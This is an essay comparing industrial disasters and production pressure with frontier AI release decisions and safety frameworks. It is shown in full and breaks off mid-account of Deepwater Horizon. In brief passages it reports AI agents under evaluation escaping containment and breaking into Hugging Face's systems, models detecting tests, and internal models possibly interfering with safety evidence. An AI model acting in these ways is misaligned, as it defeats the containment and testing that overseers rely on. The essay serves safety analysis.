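# How Production and Momentum Pressure Shape AI Deployment Safety Decisions

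## Process safety, production pressure and the decision to release an AI model

Process safety means preventing rare, severe events that arise from an industrial process, such as explosions and toxic releases, whereas personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers from accidents such as slips, falls and cuts. A refinery worker's fall from a ladder usually harms only that worker, but an explosion at the same refinery can kill people in several buildings and injure residents beyond the fence. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) based its work on this distinction. BP set up the panel after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, to examine how the company managed safety at all five of its American refineries.

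Investigators of refinery, offshore and chemical disasters have described how executives' demands for output, savings and visible progress weakened safety decisions before anyone saw the danger. AI companies seem to face similar decisions. They test powerful models for dangerous abilities under pressure from customers, investors and competitors, and someone has to judge whether the tests are good enough to justify releasing the model. It is unclear how similar these decisions are, and comparing them requires some terms from both fields.

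When operators fill a storage tank with petrol, the petrol is a hazard, meaning something with the potential to cause harm. A barrier is any equipment, rule or human check meant to prevent a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm. An alarm that sounds when the level gets too high is a barrier, and so is the operator who responds to it. A wall around the tank is also a barrier, though it only limits the harm after a spill. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines barriers more strictly, requiring them also to be effective, independent and auditable. Independence is easy to lose. If the alarm and an automatic shut-off valve both depend on one level gauge, a stuck gauge disables both.

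Now suppose the tank overflows and the vapour drifts off without meeting a spark, perhaps only because of the wind. That is a near miss. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define a near miss as an undesired event that could have turned out worse under slightly different circumstances.

### Production pressure and momentum pressure

Production pressure means demands for output, savings or speed that compete with safety work for time, money and attention. For example, a tank's alarm might be due for its yearly test, which would take the tank out of use for two days, when the plant is behind on its monthly target. The supervisor moves the test to next month because the target is more urgent, without anyone having chosen to accept a danger.

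Momentum pressure is the pull to continue a course of action because people have already announced, funded or begun it, even when new evidence counts against it. Suppose a plant has closed for repairs, its managers have promised customers a restart on Monday, and on Sunday an inspector reports a doubtful weld. The report would probably stop the work in an ordinary week, but with the restart promised for the next day, the managers are more likely to question whether the weld is really so bad.

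Production pressure takes resources away from safety work every day, even when no one has a big decision to make. Momentum pressure changes how people judge a warning once they have committed themselves. A larger budget and a spare tank would have got the alarm tested but done little about the weld, because the promise to customers would still stand. The two pressures often occur together, since an announced date leaves less time for checks and makes it harder to stop.

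*The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list. About 72% thought safety and productivity went together, and about 55% said they always or usually put safety first. The majority view makes sense over a plant's lifetime, because a fire that destroys the plant also ends production. But the respondents were largely engineers, consultants and safety staff describing their own habits, and the conflict between safety and output appears over shorter periods. Taking a tank out of service for two days to repair its alarm reduces output this month, while the benefit of a working alarm may not appear for ten years.

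The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel counted inspection, maintenance, alarms, procedures and training among the ordinary tasks of process safety. A manager can put off most of these for a while without noticing any effect. The panel warned that people "can forget to be afraid," and that a long stretch without an accident can itself make them complacent.

### From training to release

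Most of the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have published a frontier safety framework. In this policy, a company commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and, if it finds them, to taking certain precautions before going further, such as adding safeguards or limiting training or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company holds back a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

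METR, the evaluation organization that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Companies keep rewriting their frameworks. OpenAI was preparing another version of its own in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

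A model's path to release begins when researchers and engineers train it on enormous amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Executives decide how much computing power a run gets. The model can already be a hazard during training because it may be running code and using tools, so OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

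A training run that is going well is hard to interrupt, and a tight schedule tempts staff to let it continue while they look into odd behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. Such a rule would work against momentum pressure by requiring staff to justify continuing a run, when usually they have to justify stopping it.

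Capability tests overlap with training and continue after it. Specialist staff check, for instance, whether the model could help a person with modest training make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computers. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, getting the model to show its full ability. This takes time, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look safe. A deadline can shorten elicitation without leaving an obvious gap, because the tests still run and produce a score.

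Anthropic (2026) gives a small example in the published history of its framework. In 2024 the framework required tests every three months. Staff finished one round three days late, having used the extra time to improve their elicitation, and the company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation." It also found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The deadline came from a safety rule rather than a launch date, which suggests that any deadline can make testing less thorough. A drawback of the longer interval is that more time can pass between tests.

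Test results can also make a company's plans out of date within days. In August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 it had run more tests and placed Astra at that level, as *Path to Astra* describes.

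Outside testers also have limited time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations, including the research group Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The six-week period limits what the group can examine, though nothing in the arrangement ties it to a particular launch.

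Engineers meanwhile build safeguards to match what the tests found, and these serve as barriers in the industrial sense. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described four layers: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that reviews them later, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions. The first two layers mainly prevent harm, and the last two mainly limit it. AIChE's demand for independence matters here because two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same attack. Specialists try to break the safeguards before launch, so the launch date largely determines how much time they have.

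A company's own staff often start using a model before outsiders can, and this internal deployment carries its own risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the concern that a model in heavy use inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge safety. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses risks of this kind well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff can therefore be using a model before the public has any account of those risks. Even if there is no launch date to meet, momentum can build because whole teams may depend on the model by the time someone proposes restricting it.

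The company then decides whether to release the model, which means giving people outside the company access to it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. At both companies, the executives who make the decision on specialists' advice are also responsible for revenue and growth.

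Other companies' arrangements are less clear. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks and found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The study scored only the documents, so actual practice may be better or worse. The pressure of a launch date leaves reviewers less time to read a long report, find what is missing and send it back.

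Chemical plants have a comparable gate, the pre-startup safety review, which staff carry out before introducing a highly hazardous chemical into a process. Under AIChE's definition, they must confirm that the equipment matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place, that the plant has dealt with the recommendations of its hazard analysis, and that everyone involved has finished training. An inspector can check off most of these items, but an AI release has far fewer that can be checked this way. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies on written arguments about safety. Assessing those arguments takes more judgment than completing a checklist, which leaves more room for momentum pressure to influence the decision.

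With the release, the company usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests staff ran on it, the results and the safeguards. Unlike the framework, which sets the standing rules, the card covers a single model. Because it normally comes out with the model, its writers are also working to the launch date. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models together, every three to six months on a schedule separate from launches.

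After release, staff continue to watch for misuse and repair safeguards, and they can tighten access to a model that runs on the company's own computers. They cannot recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded, so the steps before release matter more for that kind of model.

### Which industrial findings apply

Monitoring safety requires deciding what to count, a problem plant managers know well. A lagging indicator, such as the number of fires in a year, measures harm or failure that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of alarms that pass their tests, measures whether barriers are working before harm occurs. Managers under pressure need leading indicators most, because lagging indicators change only after harm has occurred.

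There is good reason to think that some industrial findings about pressure apply to decisions about training, using and releasing frontier models. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities," which is close to a definition of production pressure.

Other features of AI could undermine the parallel. Older industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that AI companies have to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged, some of which could do irreversible harm. Engineers knew how petrol vapour burns long before anyone built the tank. Unlike a tank, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested, a difficulty OpenAI discusses in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

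Competition also works differently in AI than in refining. Shutting one refinery for a week does not make other refineries more dangerous. Anthropic argues that a pause can have roughly this effect in AI, because if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it is also the argument a company under production pressure would most like to believe, so the test is what companies do when a warning arrives and stopping would put them at a disadvantage. There is less evidence on this for AI companies than for refineries. The BP panel could visit the plants, interview the staff and read internal documents, while much of what outsiders know about AI release decisions comes from the companies that made them.

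## How pressure for output moves an organization toward its safety limits

When a supervisor puts off a tank alarm's yearly test by a month, usually nothing happens. But after a disaster, investigators often find many small decisions like this one, made by competent people who didn't want to take risks. Safety researchers broadly agree on how such decisions accumulate, but disagree about whether good management can stop them from accumulating. Nobody has yet shown that the same thing is happening in AI companies.

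### Drift toward an unseen boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen, a Danish specialist in industrial risk, observed that instructions never cover everything a worker has to decide. People rarely follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. He pictured the remaining choices as a space with three boundaries: the point where the company loses so much money that it fails, the point where the workload becomes more than people will accept, and the limit of safe operation.

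Rasmussen compared the day-to-day variations in how people do their jobs to the random jostling of gas molecules. On their own, these variations would have no overall direction. But workers discover which methods take less effort and managers make clear which ones cost less, so the variations that save effort or money tend to last. The organization gradually moves away from overwork and bankruptcy, which takes it toward the boundary of safe operation. If someone crosses that boundary and cannot get back, an accident may follow.

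People can tell when they are overworked, and the accounts show when a company is losing money, but it is much harder to notice when operations are close to the safety boundary. Rasmussen traced this to the barriers themselves, because a plant with several barriers can lose one without any visible effect. Suppose a tank operator starts skipping rounds because the alarm will catch any overfill, while the supervisor puts off testing the alarm because the operator is watching the level. Each is right as long as the other's barrier works, but neither knows what the other has done. Rasmussen concluded that barriers in such plants will probably decay over time where cost pressure dominates.

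One of his examples was the ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers had moved the ship to a route with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and they were pressing crews for time. People in different departments and companies were each trying to save money in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that if the mistake that set off such an accident had been prevented, another would very likely have set it off later, which is plausible but can't be tested.

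Rasmussen's account suggests that some familiar remedies are weak. If engineers widen the safety margin, people may adapt and use it up, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to locate the boundary, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise recovering.

The psychologist James Reason described the same tension as one between production and protection. O'Neill, who summarises Reason's 1997 book on organizational accidents for the website WorkSafetyHub, emphasises that long periods without a serious accident can erode protection, because there is always something more pressing to do. He adds that a company that increases production without increasing protection reduces its safety margin, even if it makes no budget cuts. If a plant doubles its output and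 keeps the same four inspectors, each inspector has twice as much to cover.

*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) also explained how several barriers can fail together. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will fail at once only one time in a thousand. But a company's culture affects every barrier it has, so it can weaken several at the same time. The same pressure for output that delays the alarm test may also leave the night shift short of staff and postpone repairs to the wall around the tank. The true chance of losing all three could then be far higher than one in a thousand, which the calculation would not show because it assumes independent failures.

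### How a warning comes to seem normal

Drift alone doesn't explain why people stop worrying about a problem they can see. The standard explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. People come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has followed, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

For years before the Challenger accident, engineers found and openly documented erosion on the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was tolerable. On the night of January 27, 1986, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because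 the seals might fail in the cold. Managers went ahead with the launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The launch had already slipped several times, and by the night of the meeting the burden of proof had reversed. NASA had normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe. Now the engineers who objected had to show that it was unsafe, and they had too little experience with cold seals to do so. Whoever has the burden of proof usually loses when evidence is thin, so under the older rule the same doubts would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

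Vaughan concluded from NASA's records that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely thought it was safe, because years of reports and reviews had given them reasons to think so. She had at first believed, as many people did, that NASA's managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind after finding that the Thiokol engineers who protested that night had been responsible for the earlier risk assessments. If her conclusion was right, replacing the managers would have done little good, since their successors would have inherited the same reports and reviews.

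The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 provided some support for this. Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing, and NASA had seen foam strikes for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found "a pattern of acceptance" throughout the organization, which had tolerated the foam without sufficient engineering justification. It also found that the program's safety processes had stopped producing warnings. The accident involved different hardware and came seventeen years after Challenger, so one bad decision by one group of managers is not enough to explain both. But both happened at the same agency, so they are weaker evidence about organizations in general.

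### Giving up output on an uncertain warning

*How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) distinguishes acute goals, such as a launch this week, from chronic goals, such as safety, which have no due date. Woods, an engineer who contributed to the Columbia investigation, observes that when pressure to meet acute goals rises, people tend to give up the tasks that serve chronic ones. In a sacrifice judgment, someone does the opposite and deliberately gives up output now because of a warning that may turn out to be nothing.

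These judgments are hard because most warnings are ambiguous. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) point out in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that a company that slowed down for every uncertain warning would struggle to meet its customers' demands, while one that explained every warning away would take far more risk than it realized. No fixed rule determines how cautious to be between these extremes. Experience is also a poor guide, because serious accidents are rare and a manager who ignores a warning will usually seem to have been right.

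Not every compromise is drift. *Characteristics of Patient Safety* (Woods and Cook, 1999) treats trading risk against production as a requirement of all real work. A hospital that refused to operate until it had removed every hazard would treat nobody. So the fact that a company accepted some risk to meet a deadline is, by itself, weak evidence of drift. It matters more whether anyone knew how much risk they were accepting, and whether they would have stopped if the warning had been stronger.

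Woods calls it a paradox that safety investments are most important when they are least affordable. When a project is late and over budget, people cut corners and an extra inspector would do the most good, but there is no money for one. Safety departments have a related problem, which Woods calls "cold water and an empty gun". They raise questions that stop progress, but have little to offer when managers ask how to fix the problem within budget. They gain influence after an accident, but as memories fade, managers start leaving them out of decisions again.

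Congressional staff reviewing NASA's reforms asked Woods how to design a safety department that would avoid this. He answered that it should be independent, involved, informed and informative, but admitted that these requirements conflict. A department outside the normal chain of command can question senior managers, but it may lose touch with daily work and end up counting things that don't matter. If it takes part in daily decisions, it knows what is going on but may come to share everyone's assumptions. Woods wanted the department to have its own funding, leaders who answer to someone outside the management chain, and a real part in decisions such as granting waivers. He knew this meant asking executives to fund a group whose job was to challenge them.

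### What a delay is worth and what a clean record shows

The following example is purely illustrative, and its numbers come from no real company. Suppose a company could delay a release by four weeks to do more safety work. Each week of delay costs it $50 million, or $200 million in all, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. Waiting pays when the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the delay:

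reduction in probability × $100 billion > $200 million

The threshold is therefore 0.2 percentage points. If four more weeks of work would lower the chance of disaster from, say, 1% to 0.7%, the delay is worth it.

If the company would bear only 5% of the loss, because the rest would fall on other people and no court could recover it, the company's own stake in the disaster is $5 billion. The delay is then worth its cost to the company only if it cuts the risk by at least 4 percentage points, twenty times the earlier threshold. A delay that cut the risk by one point would save $1 billion in expected losses, but only $50 million of that would go to the company, which would pay $200 million for the delay. Executives who calculated perfectly and cared only about the company's money would release on time.

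This example involves cold calculation, which Vaughan did not find at NASA, rather than drift or a misread warning. Better information helps people who underestimate a risk, but not a company that understands the risk and expects others to bear the harm. Making the company liable for more of that harm would address this second problem. In practice the two problems can reinforce each other, since people who would gain from a low estimate of the risk may find it easier to believe.

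The calculation leaves out what customers lose when a useful product arrives late. It also leaves out competition, and some executives argue that a cautious company only loses ground to less careful rivals. A delay reduces the risk only if staff use the time to find and fix problems. The largest difficulty is that nobody can measure a change of 0.2 points in the chance of an event that has never happened.

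A company's record of thirty releases without a disaster would not settle the matter. If each release carried the same independent risk, *p*, the chance of thirty in a row without a disaster would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 10%, so by the usual 95% standard, the record rules out only risks higher than that. If the true risk were 4% per release, the company would still have a 29% chance of reaching thirty without a disaster.

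Waiting was worthwhile only if it cut the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points, which is impossible if the total risk is below 0.2%. A safety record could therefore show that waiting is pointless only by ruling out a risk above 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 releases without an incident, or 125 years at one a month. NASA was in a similar position in 1986. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's twenty-fifth flight, and by the same arithmetic, the twenty-four safe returns before it could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. The erosion on the seals gave engineers far more information about the risk than the safe returns did.

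Even this gives the clean record too much weight, because it assumes that every release is alike. If each new product is more powerful than the last, thirty safe releases of weaker products are less reliable evidence that the next will be safe. Some harms may also take months to appear, in which case a recent release can't yet be counted as safe.

### How well the theory holds up

Woods notes that evidence of new danger looks strong and unambiguous only in hindsight. A memo about eroded seals stands out now, but in 1985 people read it alongside other memos about problems that never caused an accident. Rasmussen warned that because people routinely depart from written procedures, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule. His own theory is open to a similar objection, because most organizations that have tried to save money have made a series of small compromises, and an investigator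 working backwards from an accident will find them.

The choice of cases makes this worse. Rasmussen drew on court reports about accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They concede that these cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. Finding that out would require studying similar organizations, under similar pressure, that had no accident. If most of those had drifted just as far, drift would be a poor warning sign, even if it explained the accidents well afterwards.

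In the 1980s, a team based at the University of California, Berkeley, studied success in American air traffic control, electricity grids and the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, work that grew into the high-reliability school. According to Dekker and colleagues, the team found that jobs overlapped so that people could check each other, staff got credit for reporting errors, and in demanding moments decisions passed from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem. These organizations also faced demands for efficiency yet stayed nearly free of serious errors, which suggests that drift isn't inevitable. But the team had selected only successes, so it had no failures to compare them with. La Porte, one of the team's founders, cautioned that the features it found might be necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

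The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* he argued that some systems are so complex, and leave so little slack between their parts, that they will eventually fail catastrophically. On this view, a company could remove all production pressure and still have accidents, and it may be sensible not to run some technologies. Vaughan took a position in between, and thought good management might reduce accidents in some systems but could never prevent them all.

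Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to choose between these theories. Perrow saw operators facing a combination of failures that no one could have understood in time. Barkett and colleagues see years of informal workarounds that had become standard practice, and they call the two readings complementary. They may be right, but then we can't tell from the accident which explanation matters more. The dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to postpone an alarm test, because even if Perrow was right that some accidents are unavoidable, the test might prevent one that isn't.

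The broadest evidence is a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, which Barkett and colleagues cite. It covered thirty-three studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found consistent signs of normalized deviance in all five industries. The problem Vaughan described at NASA is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to it. But this was a qualitative review of how researchers had applied her concept, and people who look for normalized deviance are likely to find some. The review supports the claim that the process is common, though it doesn't show how often the process leads to disaster, or how much of it comes from production pressure rather than habit, poor training or badly written rules.

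### Carrying the theory over to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues make the most direct case that AI companies are drifting in this way. They identify four mechanisms in the older disasters and argue that all four now operate together in AI. Production pressure comes from commercial competition and US-China rivalry. Companies take false comfort from past success, since each generation of models released without catastrophe makes stricter standards for the next harder to justify. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how a division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, can stop a safety researcher's concerns from reaching those who decide on a release. Oversight is weak because companies mostly write, run and enforce their own tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was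 supposed to oversee.

Much of this is plausible but not well supported. For example, Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. They cite four works, including a 2014 book on superintelligence, a 2016 model of an AI race and a 2018 paper on race rhetoric. Those three came out before any company had a frontier safety framework, so they can't show how companies now make release decisions. Some frameworks put the burden where NASA originally had it, as OpenAI's does for models with High capability, but a written policy can't show whether reviewers still apply that standard two days before a launch.

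Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that AI companies are normalizing deviance, and that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies in public disagreement, and companies have repeatedly rewritten their frameworks, but both facts would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest that a learning company's policy changes should follow new information about safety, whereas those of a company normalizing deviance should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and their wording should become more permissive over time.

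The test is a good idea but may be hard to apply. Anthropic's switch to less frequent testing, for instance, relaxed a requirement that its staff had just failed to meet, but it also responded to a real concern about rushed tests, so researchers could reasonably classify it either way. Frontier companies also release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a competitor's launch. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing many revisions with accounts from former employees. This would help, but people who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to have seen drift. Until someone does this work, the paper is best read as a hypothesis with a reasonable way to test it.

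In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's good scores on common performance measures such as AUC don't make the whole system around it safe. Drawing on past disasters, they describe six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn. The lessons cover problems such as a permanent culture of rushing and a reluctance to hear bad news.

Their example of bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. When a stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, its risk staff changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed. The same thing could easily happen to a capability test, because a team that dislikes the result can revisit its choices about how to run the test. Their example of rushing is the submarine *Scorpion*, which was lost after the US Navy shortened its overhaul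 by dropping safety-critical work. This example is weaker because the cause of the sinking remains disputed.

The AI evidence in *Unsafe at any AUC* comes mostly from older and narrower systems. One algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because its developers had used healthcare spending as a measure of sickness. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. These cases show that organizations can miss risks in software much as they do in machinery, but they don't show how executives decide to release a frontier model. Kroll and colleagues say that AI companies' safety reviews lack veto power, but they list this as a symptom without documenting a case. They also reject discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical future systems, so their paper gives little direct guidance on the severe harms that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

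Their best argument that AI is not exceptional draws on a practical defence against momentum pressure already used in the technology industry, which also builds frontier models. In site reliability engineering, a company decides in advance how much downtime an online service may have, called its error budget. If the service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can usually override them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit themselves before the pressure of a particular launch begins.

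Such a limit is likely to work less well against disasters than against outages, for two reasons. An outage hurts the company's own revenue and reputation, so its leaders have a direct interest in keeping to the limit, whereas most of the harm from a disaster might fall on others. Engineers can also measure the reliability of a service that fails a few times a month, but they learn very little about the risk of a catastrophe from thirty releases without one. An AI company could still commit in advance to stop at a certain test result, but it would have to choose a result that reliably indicates danger.

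Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible assumes that someone can find it, which is difficult when the hazards are poorly understood. An engineer could take out an O-ring and measure the erosion, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are more diffuse, and that staff often can't tell whether strange behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. They think this makes the problem worse, since people can't correct problems they can't see. It may, but it also makes their theory harder to test, because without a settled standard it is unclear what anyone is deviating from. Rasmussen insisted that researchers study the control of risk separately for each type of hazard, and remarked that no control system performs better than its measurements.

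AI companies also have few accidents to learn from, while a new chemical plant can adopt rules that older plants wrote after their own accidents. The high-reliability findings may also transfer poorly to AI companies. Dekker and colleagues report that decision-makers in the successful organizations resisted adopting new technology and kept using older methods alongside it. A company whose business is building a more capable model every few months can hardly do the same.

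A technology is easiest to control before its effects are known, but people learn the effects only once it is in wide use, an old dilemma that Barkett and colleagues cite. An AI company that releases a model to a small group of users may discover failures that its own testers would never have found, whereas a refinery manager who runs a tank with an untested alarm learns almost nothing of value from the risk. Early release can therefore sometimes reduce later risk, which weakens the case for treating all pressure to release as a threat to safety. This argument is also convenient for a company that wants to release anyway. A company that released early in order to learn would start with few users, look hard for problems, and expand only when the results supported it. Barkett and colleagues recommend much the same approach, with the power to halt a release kept separate from the power to ship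 it.

AI companies also have an advantage because they employ large safety teams and discuss catastrophic risks in public, far more than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Awareness probably helps somewhat, since someone who knows the Challenger story may notice when people in a meeting start demanding proof of danger.

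The comparison with a launch is weakest on timing. The shuttle's seals could destroy it only once the boosters had fired, so a delay on the ground kept the crew safe while engineers investigated. An AI model can do harm before any release, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Delaying a release does not reduce that kind of risk, and may prolong it if staff keep using and testing the model in the meantime. The decisions that need scrutiny therefore include whether to keep the model running at all.

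## Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon: decisions to keep going

Drift can take years, but momentum pressure often acts within hours, when someone has to decide whether a warning justifies stopping an operation already under way. Two offshore disasters show this unusually well because investigators reconstructed them almost minute by minute. When the North Sea platform Piper Alpha burned in July 1988, killing 167 people, managers on two connected platforms kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with it. In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, decided that a failed safety test had succeeded, and 11 people died that night.

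### The platforms that kept pumping

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, which was connected by pipelines to Occidental's Claymore platform and Texaco's Tartan. At its peak in 1979, Piper Alpha produced 320,000 barrels a day, worth about $5 million, according to a speaker at a National Academies workshop. Output had fallen well below that by 1988, when Occidental began a large programme of construction and maintenance. The company had planned to shut the platform down for this work, but decided to keep producing.

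On July 6, workers removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal disc. The permit recording the missing valve and the permit for the pump's overhaul went into different boxes. The other pump stopped at about 21:45. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that without either pump, all three platforms would have had to shut down. The operators found only the permit for the overhaul, which had barely begun, and restarted the pump with the missing valve. Gas escaped past the disc and exploded at about 22:00.

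The operators looked for a reason not to start the pump and didn't find one, so they do not seem to have knowingly accepted a danger. But they had only a few minutes before they would have to cut production, and they treated the lack of a warning as permission to go ahead. Paté‐Cornell (1993), in *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident*, traced most of the errors behind the disaster to the organization's structure, procedures and culture.

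The managers of the Claymore and Tartan platforms knew of the fire within about twenty minutes, but both kept producing while they waited for instructions from shore. By then the gas pipelines were starting to burst in the heat. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, the Tartan line failed at about 22:20, a line carrying gas from the Frigg field at 22:50 and the Claymore line at 23:20. Claymore's manager eventually shut down on orders from Occidental's office in Aberdeen, but his crew was still releasing pressure from the gas line when it burst.

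Both managers had the formal authority to shut down their platforms. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, heard that Claymore's operating superintendent had urged his manager more than once to shut down, but the manager wanted to contact Aberdeen first. Human Factors 101 reports that crews who could see Piper burning didn't feel empowered to stop without an instruction. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* blames an industry mindset in which a shutdown was so costly that ordering one would surely end a career. Cullen's impression was that nobody had prepared senior staff on either platform for such an emergency.

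These explanations call for different remedies. A clearer rule would help a manager who thought he needed permission to shut down, but it would do little for one who feared the consequences of using his authority. If Claymore had shut down at 22:05 and Piper's crew had put the fire out by 22:15, Claymore's manager would have had to explain the lost production, and no one could have shown that the shutdown had prevented anything.

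An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper Alpha. The first gas line burst only minutes after the managers learned how serious the fire was, and a 1986 report for Occidental had warned that the gas lines would take hours to depressurize. Stopping the oil could still have weakened the fire heating those lines, since some oil was probably flowing back from the shared pipeline. The episode is therefore better evidence of how people behave when stopping is expensive than of how many deaths the delay caused.

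According to the energy secretary's summary of Cullen's findings to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990), senior managers at Occidental had been "too easily satisfied" that safety was being maintained. The permit system had already broken down in an earlier accident, for which the authorities prosecuted the company. Cullen recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its case. That requirement puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to operate. It works best for decisions that allow months of preparation, though a good safety case could also specify in advance what a manager should do when a neighbouring platform catches fire.

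### A late and expensive well

BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon from the drilling company Transocean to drill its Macondo well, about a mile below the surface of the Gulf. By April 20, 2010, the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The rig and its services cost about $1 million a day, so a ten-hour delay cost roughly $400,000.

The Deepwater Horizon crew had found oil and needed only to seal the well and leave, so that a cheaper rig could finish the job. Cement at the bottom and the weight of the drilling mud were holding the oil and gas down. If both failed, the crew could close the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so the cement would have to hold back much more of the pressure.

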